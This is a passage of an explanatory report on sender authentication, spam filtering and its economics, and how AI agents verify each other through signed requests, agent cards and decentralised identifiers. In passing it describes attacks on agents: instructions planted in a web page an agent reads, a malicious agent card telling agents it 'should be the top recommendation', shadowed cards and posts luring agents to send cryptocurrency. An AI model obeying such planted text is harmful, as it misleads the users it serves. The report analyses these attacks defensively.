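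In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had since fallen by 75%. Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, also announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo backed them. Google counts a domain as a bulk sender if it sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, including mail from its subdomains. A domain that reaches this level once remains a bulk sender permanently. Its main obligations are:

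- Set up both SPF and DKIM, and publish a DMARC record, for which the policy "none" is enough.
- Make the From domain align with the SPF domain or the DKIM domain.
- Let people leave marketing lists with one click, and act on their requests within 48 hours.
- Keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%.

A sender of 5,000 messages a day would reach a 0.3% limit on spam complaints with 15 reports. Without authentication, the limit would be unworkable, because forgers could draw complaints against an innocent domain by sending spam in its name.

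Senders reacted quickly. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. DMARC was already nine years old, so this shows how much power a large mailbox provider has over everyone who wants to reach its users. Many senders did the minimum, however. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, most email marketers chose the policy "none", which asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. They also gave no address for reports, so they would not hear about the forgeries.

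Google's best-known result is a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, with 265 billion fewer sent in 2024. Google's Kumaran gave both figures to a Forbes writer in October 2024, a year after announcing the rules, and Valimail and others repeated them from there. If both figures describe the same mail, unauthenticated messages to Gmail users would have fallen from roughly 408 billion to 143 billion.

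This is strong evidence that senders changed their set-up, but weak evidence of how much unwanted mail disappeared, because the count falls whether a newsletter or a spammer starts signing its mail. In December, Wen (2024), a Google product manager, reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users had flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited security features launched over the past year and described new AI filters in particular, so the sender rules' contribution is unknown.

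Google tightened enforcement in stages. In the 2024 version of its rules, it said it would reject mail gradually and urged senders to fix their systems during a period of temporary failures. In November 2025 it began to increase both temporary and permanent rejections. Bulk mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or whose From line doesn't align with the authenticated domain, may now bounce or land in the spam folder. The rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they don't protect companies that use Google's paid business service.

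### Signed telephone calls

Caller ID had the same weakness as the From line. A business telephone system could supply almost any number, and the network would display it. The United States addressed this with a pair of standards, STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts signs a short record containing the calling number, the number called, the time and a grade for how well the company can vouch for the caller's right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature against the signer's certificate and may then show the call as verified.

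The grade, or attestation level, expresses how much the signing company knows:

- **A:** it knows the customer and has established that the customer may use this number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but hasn't established a right to the number.
- **C:** it knows only where the call entered its network, for example through a foreign gateway.

A bank can authorise email sent in its own name. On the telephone network, a phone company vouches for its customer, so the grade it gives a call is only as reliable as its checks. The company may also earn money from the calls it signs.

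Most calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) covers phone companies that use TransNexus software. Of the calls they received, 41% were signed (28.2% with an A attestation, 3.9% with a B and 8.9% with a C). Signatures travel only over internet-based links, and older equipment along the route drops them. In its 2026 robocall report, TNS, which analyses call traffic for carriers, found a gap in signed traffic between the largest carriers and smaller ones, and concluded that it is undermining progress against robocalls.

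A signature doesn't mean that a call is welcome, either. Robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recording, are often signed. Some are legal and useful, such as a school's closure notice, so a signed robocall isn't necessarily a failure of the system. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that robocalls with B-level signatures fell by 14.4% that month, after a sharp rise in October and November, while those with A-level signatures rose by only 0.3%. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* found signed robocalls mostly unchanged at all three signature levels.

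TNS concludes that even an A-level attestation now gives less assurance than it did. One reason is SIM box fraud, in which a device holding many ordinary mobile SIM cards feeds bulk calls into the network. Each call looks to the carrier like one from a regular subscriber with a valid number, so the carrier can sign it in good faith.

TransNexus suspects that some providers sign calls and then deliberately route them over older links that drop the signature, so that nobody downstream can see who signed. It has not proved this, but the motive is plausible, because investigators use signatures to trace unwanted calls back to the company where they started. A provider that profits from such calls would not want to be traced.

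US regulators are now focusing on the companies that sign and carry calls. The Federal Communications Commission's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on May 20, proposes to write the three grades into the agency's rules and raise the standards for awarding them. It would also set specific requirements for phone companies to know the providers that hand them calls, and cut off providers that enable illegal calls.

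## How did email learn to filter spam, and why does spam persist?

Authentication identifies the domain responsible for a message, but the mail server must still determine whether its users want the message. Engineers were working on that problem years before SPF or DKIM existed. They began with shared lists of bad addresses, then built software that learned which words were common in spam, and later scored senders based on complaints about them. Large mail providers now combine these methods.

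### Shared lists of bad addresses

According to Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began listing network addresses that had sent them spam in 1997. Other networks used the list to block all traffic from those addresses. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, recalls that a colleague, Eric Ziegast, thought this was excessive because blocking only the email would be enough. That October, Ziegast copied the list into DNS and wrote four lines of mail-server rules to look addresses up there.

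Blocklists still work much like this. Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to the clinic's mail server, which uses a blocklist called bad.example.com.

1. The server reverses the four parts of the address and adds the list's name, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It looks that name up in DNS, as it would look up a website.
3. If the list contains the address, the answer is a dummy value, usually 127.0.0.2, often with a line of text that gives the reason. Otherwise the lookup finds nothing.
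4. The server refuses the connection, or adds the result to an overall spam score.

The check uses almost no resources because the server can refuse a message before receiving it. Such a check would suit an agent whose operator pays for every word its model reads.

Levine warns that anyone who uses a blocklist hands part of their server's management to the people who run the list. Some operators who wanted to shut down their lists added every internet address to them, so any server that trusted them would have refused all its mail. Somebody else re-registered the domain of an abandoned list and set it to answer every query. Levine's specification therefore requires every list to include 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1. A server that regularly looks up both can notice when a list has started to block everything or nothing.

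Spammers responded to blocklists by renting or building botnets, which are networks of other people's computers that malware has taken over and whose addresses have no bad history yet. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compared how much spam from machines in the Storm botnet got through before and after each machine's address appeared on a large blocklist. Less got through afterwards at most of the 10,879 domains examined, though filters that had learned to recognise the content may explain part of the drop. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

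A blocklist's usefulness depends on how hard it is for spammers to replace a blocked address. Hijacking another computer to get a new address takes some work, but an agent can make a new key pair in a fraction of a second. A list of bad keys would therefore stop little spam unless new keys were harder to get or recipients distrusted them.

### Filters that learn from words

Early content filters followed handwritten rules, such as blocking any message with a subject line in capitals. Users had to keep the rules up to date, and each rule could only classify a message as spam or not. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described software that learned from messages people had already sorted and estimated the probability that a new message was spam.

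The method rests on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds:

odds of spam after reading = odds of spam before reading × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

A word's ratio is the share of spam that contains it divided by the share of wanted mail that contains it. If spam and wanted mail are equally common, the odds of spam start at 1 to 1. A message to the clinic contains "refinance", which is 20 times as common in spam, and "appointment", which is 8 times as common in wanted mail. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 1 × 20 × 1/8 = 2.5 to 1, so the probability of spam is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

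Whether 71% is enough to block the message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Sahami and colleagues thought losing a wanted message was far worse than seeing a junk one, and required a 99.9% probability of spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a simpler filter of the same kind that required 90%. Both filters would let the message to the clinic through. If it also contained another word that is 20 times likelier in spam, the odds would rise to 50 to 1, or 98%, and Graham's filter would block it while the stricter one would still let it through.

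The starting odds matter as much as the words. In the real mailbox that Sahami and colleagues tested, about a fifth of the mail was junk, so the starting odds of junk were 1 to 4. The first two words raise those odds to only 0.625 to 1, a probability of 38%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that words appear independently of one another within spam and within wanted mail, but words such as "free" and "money" tend to appear together. The filter therefore counts much the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that this made their probabilities inaccurate, but found that 99.9% still worked as a cut-off.

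They also used clues other than words, including the hour of sending, the sender's type of domain and the amount of punctuation in the subject line. In a test on 251 stored messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of the junk, and 2.9% of the messages it flagged were wanted mail. With the extra clues and some typical phrases, it caught 98.3% and flagged no wanted mail.

The filter did worse on live mail. The researchers trained it on one person's mail from the previous year and ran it on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 wanted ones (1.7%). One of the three was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news items about "hype" in the search industry. The researchers judged that the user would have lost nothing important, but in another week the filter might have flagged a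 job offer.

Graham reported better results from a filter trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail. The filter judged each message by only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from neutral, and it doubled the word counts from wanted mail so that it would err towards delivering messages.

These results came from Graham's own mailbox, by design. He often received mail about the programming language Lisp and never received spam about it, so the word worked almost like a password. A clinic's filter would learn the names of its doctors and local insurers in the same way. A spammer cannot see which words mark mail as legitimate in a particular mailbox, and so has trouble writing one message that gets past thousands of filters.

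### How spammers answered

A spammer can lower a message's spam score by adding words common in legitimate mail or by hiding words typical of spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) described attempts at both and reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

Spammers padded their messages with random dictionary words or passages from books. Most of these words had never appeared in the recipient's mail, so the filter treated them as nearly neutral. Padding works only with words that are common in that recipient's wanted mail. In the clinic's example, one more word like "appointment" would cut the odds of spam from 2.5 to about 0.3, a probability of 24%, but the spammer has to guess the word.

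Misspelling words made spam easier to detect. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate email. Splitting a word into separate letters failed for the same reason. Some spammers sent their pitch as an image so that there were no words to count, but the filter could still use the code that displayed the image and the link to it, both of which were strong evidence of spam. Images did add work for defenders, and engineers at Google later listed converting them to text among the useful but resource-intensive steps in filtering.

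Most of the spam that Graham's filter missed consisted of a bland sentence or two and a link to a website with the sales pitch. Graham suggested that filters could follow the link and evaluate the page. He thought that rewriting a whole pitch in neutral language "would take AI".

Graham also predicted that good enough filters would make spam unprofitable and that spammers would stop. But by 2008, spam had grown to an estimated 120 billion messages a day. Kanich and colleagues explain that spammers responded to content filters by building software that automatically varied every message, and by sending more messages to make up for those caught.

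### Reputation built from complaints

A spammer can easily reword a message, but a sender's history is harder to change. Once authentication had made domain names hard to forge, providers could record how each domain behaved. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes one such system.

*The War Against Spam*, a short paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail filters spam. For each source, such as a domain or a network address, Gmail counts spam and wanted messages, based on its automatic filters and on users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It uses these counts to compute a score for the source, which feeds into the rest of the system. Mail from sources with very low scores goes straight to the spam folder. A learned model also weighs a very large number of clues about each message, so engineers don't have to decide by hand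 how much each clue should count.

According to the paper, many users never click either button. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, a system that treats silence as approval will learn that the spam is wanted. Users are even less likely to report wanted mail that was blocked, because few of them look in their spam folders. Graham had noticed that this gets worse as filters improve, because people stop checking what a good filter has caught. Users also disagree about what spam is. Google counts any mail the user doesn't want as spam, so the same newsletter can be spam to one user and not to another.

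Spammers then exploited the reputations of respected free email services, whose mail passes SPF and DKIM, by opening thousands of accounts there. The services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, so spammers passed the puzzles to people who solved them for pay or without knowing their purpose. Moltbook's reverse puzzle can be outsourced in the same way.

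Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, says a sender's email reputation now depends on the history of its addresses and domains and on how recipients engage with its mail. It knows of no internet provider that still offers senders a place on a list of approved addresses. Senders therefore have to keep earning a good reputation, and new senders start without one.

### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

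When few messages are malicious, even a filter that is right 99% of the time can block as many good messages as bad ones. Suppose a network carries a million messages a day, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. The filter stops 9,900 of these and lets 100 through. It also wrongly stops 1% of the 990,000 good messages, which is another 9,900.

The same filter looks excellent or useless depending on how common the attacks are:

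| Malicious share of a million messages | Malicious, blocked | Malicious, delivered | Good, blocked | Malicious share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |

This is called the base-rate problem. The filter's verdict multiplies the odds that a message is malicious by 99, but when 1% of messages are malicious, those odds start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 1 to 1. Ordinary spam has been common enough in email for filters to do well on it, but carefully made phishing is much rarer. If this filter ran on Moltbook, where 10a Labs classed 1.48% of posts as malicious, about 60% of the posts it blocked would be malicious.

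If 1% of messages are malicious, the filter would have to flag about one good message in 10,000, instead of one in 100, for good messages to make up only 1% of those it blocks. An alternative is to apply the filter only where attacks are concentrated. If 900,000 of the million messages come from established contacts who send nothing malicious, the filter need only examine the other 100,000. It still catches 9,900 malicious messages but blocks 900 good ones instead of 9,900.

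All 900 of those come from strangers, though, so the burden falls entirely on the people who were already hardest to hear from. Similarly, Graham rejected stricter filtering of unknown addresses because old friends sometimes write from new accounts. Such filtering also fails when a thief takes over an established contact's account.

### What a spam campaign earns

Nobody had good figures on spammers' income until Kanich and colleagues found a way to measure it without sending spam themselves. The controllers of the Storm botnet sent orders to infected machines through relay computers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and altered the orders passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copies recorded visits but took no payment.

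Over 26 days, the machines behind those relays tried to send pharmacy advertisements to 347,590,389 addresses. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million. The advertisements brought 10,522 visits to the site. The researchers counted the 28 visitors who reached the purchase page as sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages attempted.

Filters already worked very well. Of the pharmacy spam sent to the researchers' test accounts, about 68 messages in a million reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

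The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day and, if it ran all year, $3.5 million. They warned that this was a single data point and that other campaigns would have different results.

Revenue came to about $8 per million messages, and the senders probably kept half of that as commission. At the time, hiring someone to send a million spam messages cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost money on every batch. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were running the advertising campaigns for themselves, using machines they had already hijacked. Storm also used spam to infect more machines. Other campaigns invited people to download a program, and about one recipient in 265,000 ran the researchers'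 harmless version in one campaign and one in 178,000 in another.

Better filters did not end spam because email costs so little to send. A paper mailing cost at least $250 per thousand letters, so advertisers had to choose recipients with some care. Sending another million emails costs almost nothing, so a spammer who loses nine-tenths of the audience to filters can send ten times as many. Recipients bear most of the burden. If a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose about 278 hours in total.

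The margins were also thin, which Kanich and colleagues found somewhat encouraging because a small new expense might make such a campaign unprofitable.

### Why payments were a better target than messages

Besides email, a spammer who sells pills needs a website, a domain name, a computer to host the site, and someone to take the money and ship the goods. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed this whole chain to find which part would be hardest to replace.

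Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and traced the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed over 100 orders with prepaid Visa cards, which showed them where each payment went. The 76 purchases with complete records went through only 13 banks. When sellers were weighted by the volume of spam advertising them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60%.

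Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, with one Russian registrar accounting for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But spammers could buy new domains in bulk for under a dollar each and quickly switch registrars or hosting companies. Opening a merchant account, however, took days or weeks of checks by a bank, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. When Levchenko and colleagues ordered again four months later, several sellers had changed banks. Most had moved to another bank already on the list, and the other three had moved to the same new bank.

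One proposal was for card-issuing banks in Western countries to refuse certain kinds of payment to the few banks that served spammers. Investigators could find a seller's new bank with a handful of test purchases, faster than the seller could open another account. American card issuers had already done something similar with payments to online gambling sites.

Levchenko and colleagues did not test the proposal, and they expected political resistance, partly because the goods may have been legal where the banks were. They also noted that herbal remedies are largely unregulated, so there was less legal basis for blocking them. Card networks later put pressure on such sellers. One person in the trade complained that only about half of the payments from some countries were going through on a couple of sales programmes.

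This approach works against spammers who sell things by credit card. A phisher who steals a password needs no merchant account, and the Moltbook posts meant to get agents to send cryptocurrency involved direct transfers, which no card issuer could refuse. To find a similar point of control, an agent network would have to look at how its agents pay one another.

### What changes when a model writes the message

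Language models can now do the rewriting that Graham thought would take AI. They can turn a sales pitch or a fake invoice into ordinary, correctly spelled prose and word it differently for every recipient. When spam uses the same vocabulary as wanted mail, each word's ratio moves towards 1, which gives the word filter little evidence for telling them apart. Varied wording also weakens checks for repeated text. Zenity Labs got past Moltbook's duplicate check by varying its posts.

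Cheap advertising spam may gain less than it seems from having a model write each message individually. A 150-word message is about 200 tokens, so a million messages need 200 million tokens. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $20, more than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million messages. A spammer in that business would do better to have a model write a few thousand versions and reuse them.

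Phishing is different because a well-chosen message works much more often. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University, 16% of recipients gave up their login details when the request came from an unknown sender, and 72% did when it appeared to come from a friend. Neither figure is comparable with a sales rate, but success rates anywhere near these make a single message worth some effort. Finding out who someone's friends are and writing like one of them used to take a person's time, and a model can do much of that work.

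However well a spam message is written, filters can still check the history of the account or domain that sent it and, usually, the link or request it contains. Defenders also have better models. Gmail users flagged fewer scams in the 2024 holiday season, and Google credited its new AI filters, which may explain part of the drop. But users can flag only the scams they recognise, so more convincing scams could also have lowered the count. Reputation systems have the same weakness, because people don't complain about a sender who fools them completely.

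## How can one agent check which agent it is dealing with?

DKIM lets a mail provider tie an email to the domain that signed it. Agents mostly reach one another through web requests, which have long lacked anything similar. A program that contacts a website identifies itself with a line of text called the User-Agent, which any other program can copy. Some operators publish the network addresses their agents use, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, where an address may have recently belonged to someone else. A shared password works between partners, but it doesn't help an agent contacting a clinic for the first time.

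An agent can check another agent's signature without prior arrangement if it can find the right public key. The methods now in use differ mainly in where the agent looks for the key: on the sender's website, through a link in a signed agent card, or in a public registry.

### Signed web requests

Under a protocol called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs the web requests it sends. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Major works at Google. An IETF working group adopted their draft on September 1, 2026, and intends it to become a standard.

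A signed request carries three extra headers, which are lines that travel ahead of the request's content:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the time of signing, the expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
- **Signature** holds the signature itself.

The agent must sign the name of the site it is contacting, the Signature-Agent line and the two times. Signing the site's name stops a malicious website that receives a signed request from forwarding it to the clinic and passing for the agent. Signing the rest of the request is optional, including the page requested, the method (whether the request fetches or submits something) and the body (the content). If an agent signs only the minimum, anyone who gets hold of one request can attach its signature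 to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which could still give a thief up to a day to use a stolen signature.

To protect the body, the agent hashes it and signs the hash, as DKIM does. Meunier and Major chose not to require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages, and hashing would force an agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. But the body of a request for medical records names the patient and the place to send the records. The clinic can insist on a signed body, because the protocol lets a site refuse a request and reply with a list of the parts it wants signed.

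To find the public key, the receiving server fetches a file called the key directory from a fixed location at the Signature-Agent address. It uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and confirms which domain is answering, and then picks out the key that matches the fingerprint. It keeps a copy so it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.

A server that stores copies of keys has to record where each key came from. Suppose a thief publishes a key on thief.example and contacts the clinic once, and the clinic's server stores the key. The thief then signs a second request with the same key but gives assistant.example as the Signature-Agent address. A server that looked up keys by fingerprint alone would find the thief's key, validate the signature and credit the request to assistant.example. The owner of assistant.example would never notice, because nobody fetched its directory. Meunier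 and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

Fetching the directory is also risky because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could point the clinic's server at an enormous file, a site that sends one byte at a time, or a machine inside the clinic's own network. The server should limit the size and duration of each download and refuse internal addresses.

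An expiry time limits how long a thief can resend a copied request. A server can block resent copies altogether if each sender signs a single-use number, called a nonce, and the server keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. Web Bot Auth leaves this check to each site. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system built on Web Bot Auth that requires a nonce and limits signatures to five minutes. In the first version, the server recorded the nonce only after fetching the operator's key, so two copies of a request that arrived together could both pass if the server had not yet fetched that key. The corrected version records the nonce first.

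The whole exchange, including checks on payment and permission, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request on one virtual processor. This is fast enough to check every request before a language model reads any of it.

### The clinic checks a request

Suppose the patient's assistant comes from a company that owns assistant.example, and that the clinic follows the stricter practices above.

1. The company publishes its public key in the directory on assistant.example, long before any request.
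2. The patient's agent writes its request for the records. The company's software hashes the body, adds a nonce, sets the expiry five minutes ahead, and signs all of this together with the clinic's site name, the method, the page and the Signature-Agent line.
3. The clinic's server refuses the request if the signature has expired or does not cover the body's hash.
4. The server looks for the nonce in its list. If the nonce is there, it refuses the request, and otherwise it adds the nonce.
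5. The server looks for a stored key that came from assistant.example and matches the fingerprint. If it has none, it fetches the directory.
6. The server checks the signature against the request as it arrived, then hashes the body itself and compares the two hashes.
7. The server stores the result, "verified, assistant.example", where the text of the message cannot overwrite it. Only then does the booking agent's model read the request.

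Attackers would fare differently depending on what they did:

| What the attacker does | Result at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Names assistant.example but signs with the attacker's own key | Fails, because assistant.example does not publish that key |
| Resends a copy of the patient's request a minute later | Fails only because the clinic records nonces |
| Keeps the signature and changes where the records should go | Fails only because the signature covers the body |
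| Registers assistant-health.example and publishes a key there | Passes for assistant-health.example |
| Steals the company's secret key | Passes until the clinic's stored copy of that key lapses |
| Plants instructions in a web page that the real agent reads | Passes for assistant.example |

After a successful check, the clinic knows that someone with a key published at assistant.example signed this request. If it has dealt with that address before, it can recognise the same party, limit how many requests it accepts from it, or block it. It learns nothing about the patient, because a company can sign for all its customers with one key. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, since websites could use it to track that person. They also leave delegation and authorisation out of the protocol.

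If the directory is offline, the clinic may be unable to tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major suggest treating such a signature as "unverified" rather than "invalid", since an outage at the company is not evidence against the sender. They take the same view of missing signatures. Most web requests are unsigned, so the clinic can't learn anything about who sent a request from the lack of a signature.

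Someone who runs an agent at home may not own a domain, but the protocol also accepts keys published at an ordinary page address, including one on a shared hosting service. HTTPS confirms the hosting service but not which of its users controls the page, so the clinic should treat the full address as the identity rather than the domain.

It is too early for good figures on how many agents sign their requests. Adoption may depend on a few large companies, as it did for email. According to Chowdhury, more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare. If Cloudflare began to treat unsigned agents much worse than signed ones, operators would have a strong reason to sign, as bulk mailers did when Gmail changed its rules.

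### Signed agent cards

The clinic can identify a caller from its signed request. The patient's agent also needs to know that the booking agent it has found belongs to the clinic before it sends her name and insurance number. In the A2A protocol, it relies on the clinic's agent card for this.

Version 1.0 of A2A introduced the current form of the card. The project's foundation dates this version to March 12, 2026, when the specification froze (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Google's *A year of open collaboration* (April 2026) also places the release in March. Guides from 2025 describe an older format with a different file name.

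*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's fourteen fields, eight of which are required. The required fields give the agent's name, a description, its version, the addresses and connection types it accepts, its technical capabilities, its input and output formats, and its skills. Each skill has a name and description and may include sample requests. The optional fields include the organisation behind the agent, how callers must authenticate, and signatures. A card can therefore be valid without naming that organisation or requiring callers to authenticate.

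Before signing a card, the signer converts it, without its signatures, into a standard form with sorted fields and no optional spaces. This is necessary because two programs may write the same card with different spacing or field order, and either difference would change the hash. The signer then signs the standard text and attaches the signature, with a label for the key and usually a link to the file that holds the public key. The patient's agent converts the card in the same way, fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has replaced the clinic's contact address with their own.

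A thief who replaces the whole card can sign the replacement with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. So the patient's agent has to decide which keys it will accept for this clinic, for instance only those on the clinic's own domain. Ghumare similarly notes that verifying the signature establishes that the card is intact, and that whether to trust the organisation behind the key is a separate decision.

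According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the A2A specification as of November 2, 2026 made card signatures optional and recommended that clients verify them when present. In practice both sides have to switch the feature on. For example, *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as independent options. Because signatures are optional, someone who can alter a card can also delete its signature, so that it looks like any other unsigned card. The patient's agent would notice only if it already knew that the clinic signs its cards.

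How far an agent can trust an unsigned card depends on where it got the card. If it fetched the card over HTTPS from the clinic's own domain, the card came from the clinic's web server, which is reasonable evidence that it is genuine unless someone has broken into the server. A signature also protects against a break-in if the clinic keeps the signing key on another machine. An unsigned card from a directory or another agent is much weaker evidence, because anyone along the way could have changed it. Ghumare cites an attack that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, calls shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the contact address.

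A correctly signed card can still be misleading, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out, because the signer wrote the claims in it. They looked for cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers, reading only the cards' text, judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests, and a signature would have confirmed only that the agent's publisher wrote this.

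The count of 310 amounts to about one domain in 116,000, although more than 150 organisations support A2A according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The survey probably missed many working agents, because it checked only registered domains, not subdomains or company networks, and discarded files that lacked a field new to version 1.0. Even so, public agents that a stranger could look up this way seem to be rare.

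### Identifiers that need no domain

Both methods depend on domain names, which cost money every year and which a registrar or a court can take away. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that leads to a public key without a domain. Some kinds encode the key itself, and others point to an entry in a public registry, often on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single one can rewrite. The owner proves control of the DID by signing a message with the matching secret key.

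*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how an agent, Y, might try to impersonate a trading agent, X, in a registry of this kind. If Y presents X's identifier, it cannot produce a valid signature, because it doesn't have X's secret key. If Y presents its own identifier and claims to be X, the signature is valid, but the counterparty can look up the identifier in the registry and see that it belongs to Y. The second defence works only if the counterparty already knows X's identifier, because X's name alone gives it nothing to compare with Y's entry.

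Verifiable credentials help with that. A credential is a statement about an identifier, signed by an issuer. Suppose a medical licensing board issued one stating that a certain identifier belongs to a licensed clinic. The patient's agent would:

1. check the board's signature on the credential,
2. check that the credential has not expired and that the board has not withdrawn it,
3. send the clinic's agent a fresh random number and have it sign the number with the key behind that identifier.

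The last step is necessary because a credential is only text, which a thief could copy. The patient's agent also needs the board's public key and a reason to trust the board. As with signed notes about forwarded email, the agent has to decide whether to trust whoever vouches for the sender, rather than the sender itself. This helps more when there are a few well-known issuers, such as licensing boards, than when anyone can issue credentials.

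MolTrust, a Swiss company, has run a system of this kind for agents since March 2026. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the registry holds only dozens of agents and is run by one organisation, but that anyone with an issuer's key can check a credential without the company's help.

ERC-8004, which is far larger, is a set of rules for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent and receive a permanent number, which can point to a file describing the agent and its services. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13.

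| Blockchain | Registered agents | No link to a description | Valid file that declares a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 agent registrations, of which roughly 12,000 declare a service that another agent could contact. Fewer may respond, since the study counted only declarations. The totals are reliable because the registrations are public and the study covers all of them. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found a similar pattern among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. Only 2,144 had a link, and the researchers could retrieve structured details for 72.

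Many agents were registered in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total there. Some bulk registration is legitimate, because a platform may register agents for its users and then hand them over. On Base, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them. But because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer or sell, the agent that a clinic dealt with in spring may keep the same number and belong to someone else by autumn.

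### Names and look-alikes

People and language models don't recognise long strings of characters, so identifiers need readable names. A naming service takes a name and returns an address, a key or both, as DNS already does for internet domains. According to Ghumare, A2A has no standard registry of agents, and discovery relies on a fixed location on a known domain plus whatever catalogues people choose to run. An agent's domain therefore serves as its name for most purposes. ERC-8004 identifies agents by number, and an agent's description file may link to a name in the Ethereum Name Service, which maps names to blockchain accounts.

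A naming service can guarantee that no two agents have exactly the same name, but it is much harder to stop someone from registering a similar one, such as assistant-health.example. Some similar names use letters from other alphabets that look identical on a screen. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list such characters and deceptive web addresses among the ways to manipulate an agent card.

The name in a card or a registration file is free text, like an email's display name, so it offers no protection. Descriptions are little better, since 77% of the ERC-8004 agents with a usable description use one of the same fifty texts, mostly templates.

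Exact comparison catches a look-alike address only if the clinic already knows the real one. To identify a stranger, the clinic needs either someone to vouch for it, such as the licensing board, or a naming service that checks who may hold a name. Such checks cost money and take time, and they favour organisations with paperwork over a person who runs an agent at home.

### Stolen keys

Signing guards against leaks like Moltbook's, but a thief who copies the secret key from the operator can sign as the operator from anywhere.

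Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key has been stolen. The operator deletes the key from its directory, and each website stops accepting it when its stored copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a stolen key could work for up to a day after the operator deletes it, and longer at a site that ignores the limit. Meunier and Major call short-lived signatures the only faster remedy. That seems right when a thief has copied a signed request, but a thief who has the key can keep signing new ones.

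The operator keeps its identity when it replaces a key, because the clinic recognises the address. If the identifier encodes the key instead, an owner who loses the key also loses the identifier and any trust built up under it, unless a registry lets the owner attach a new key.
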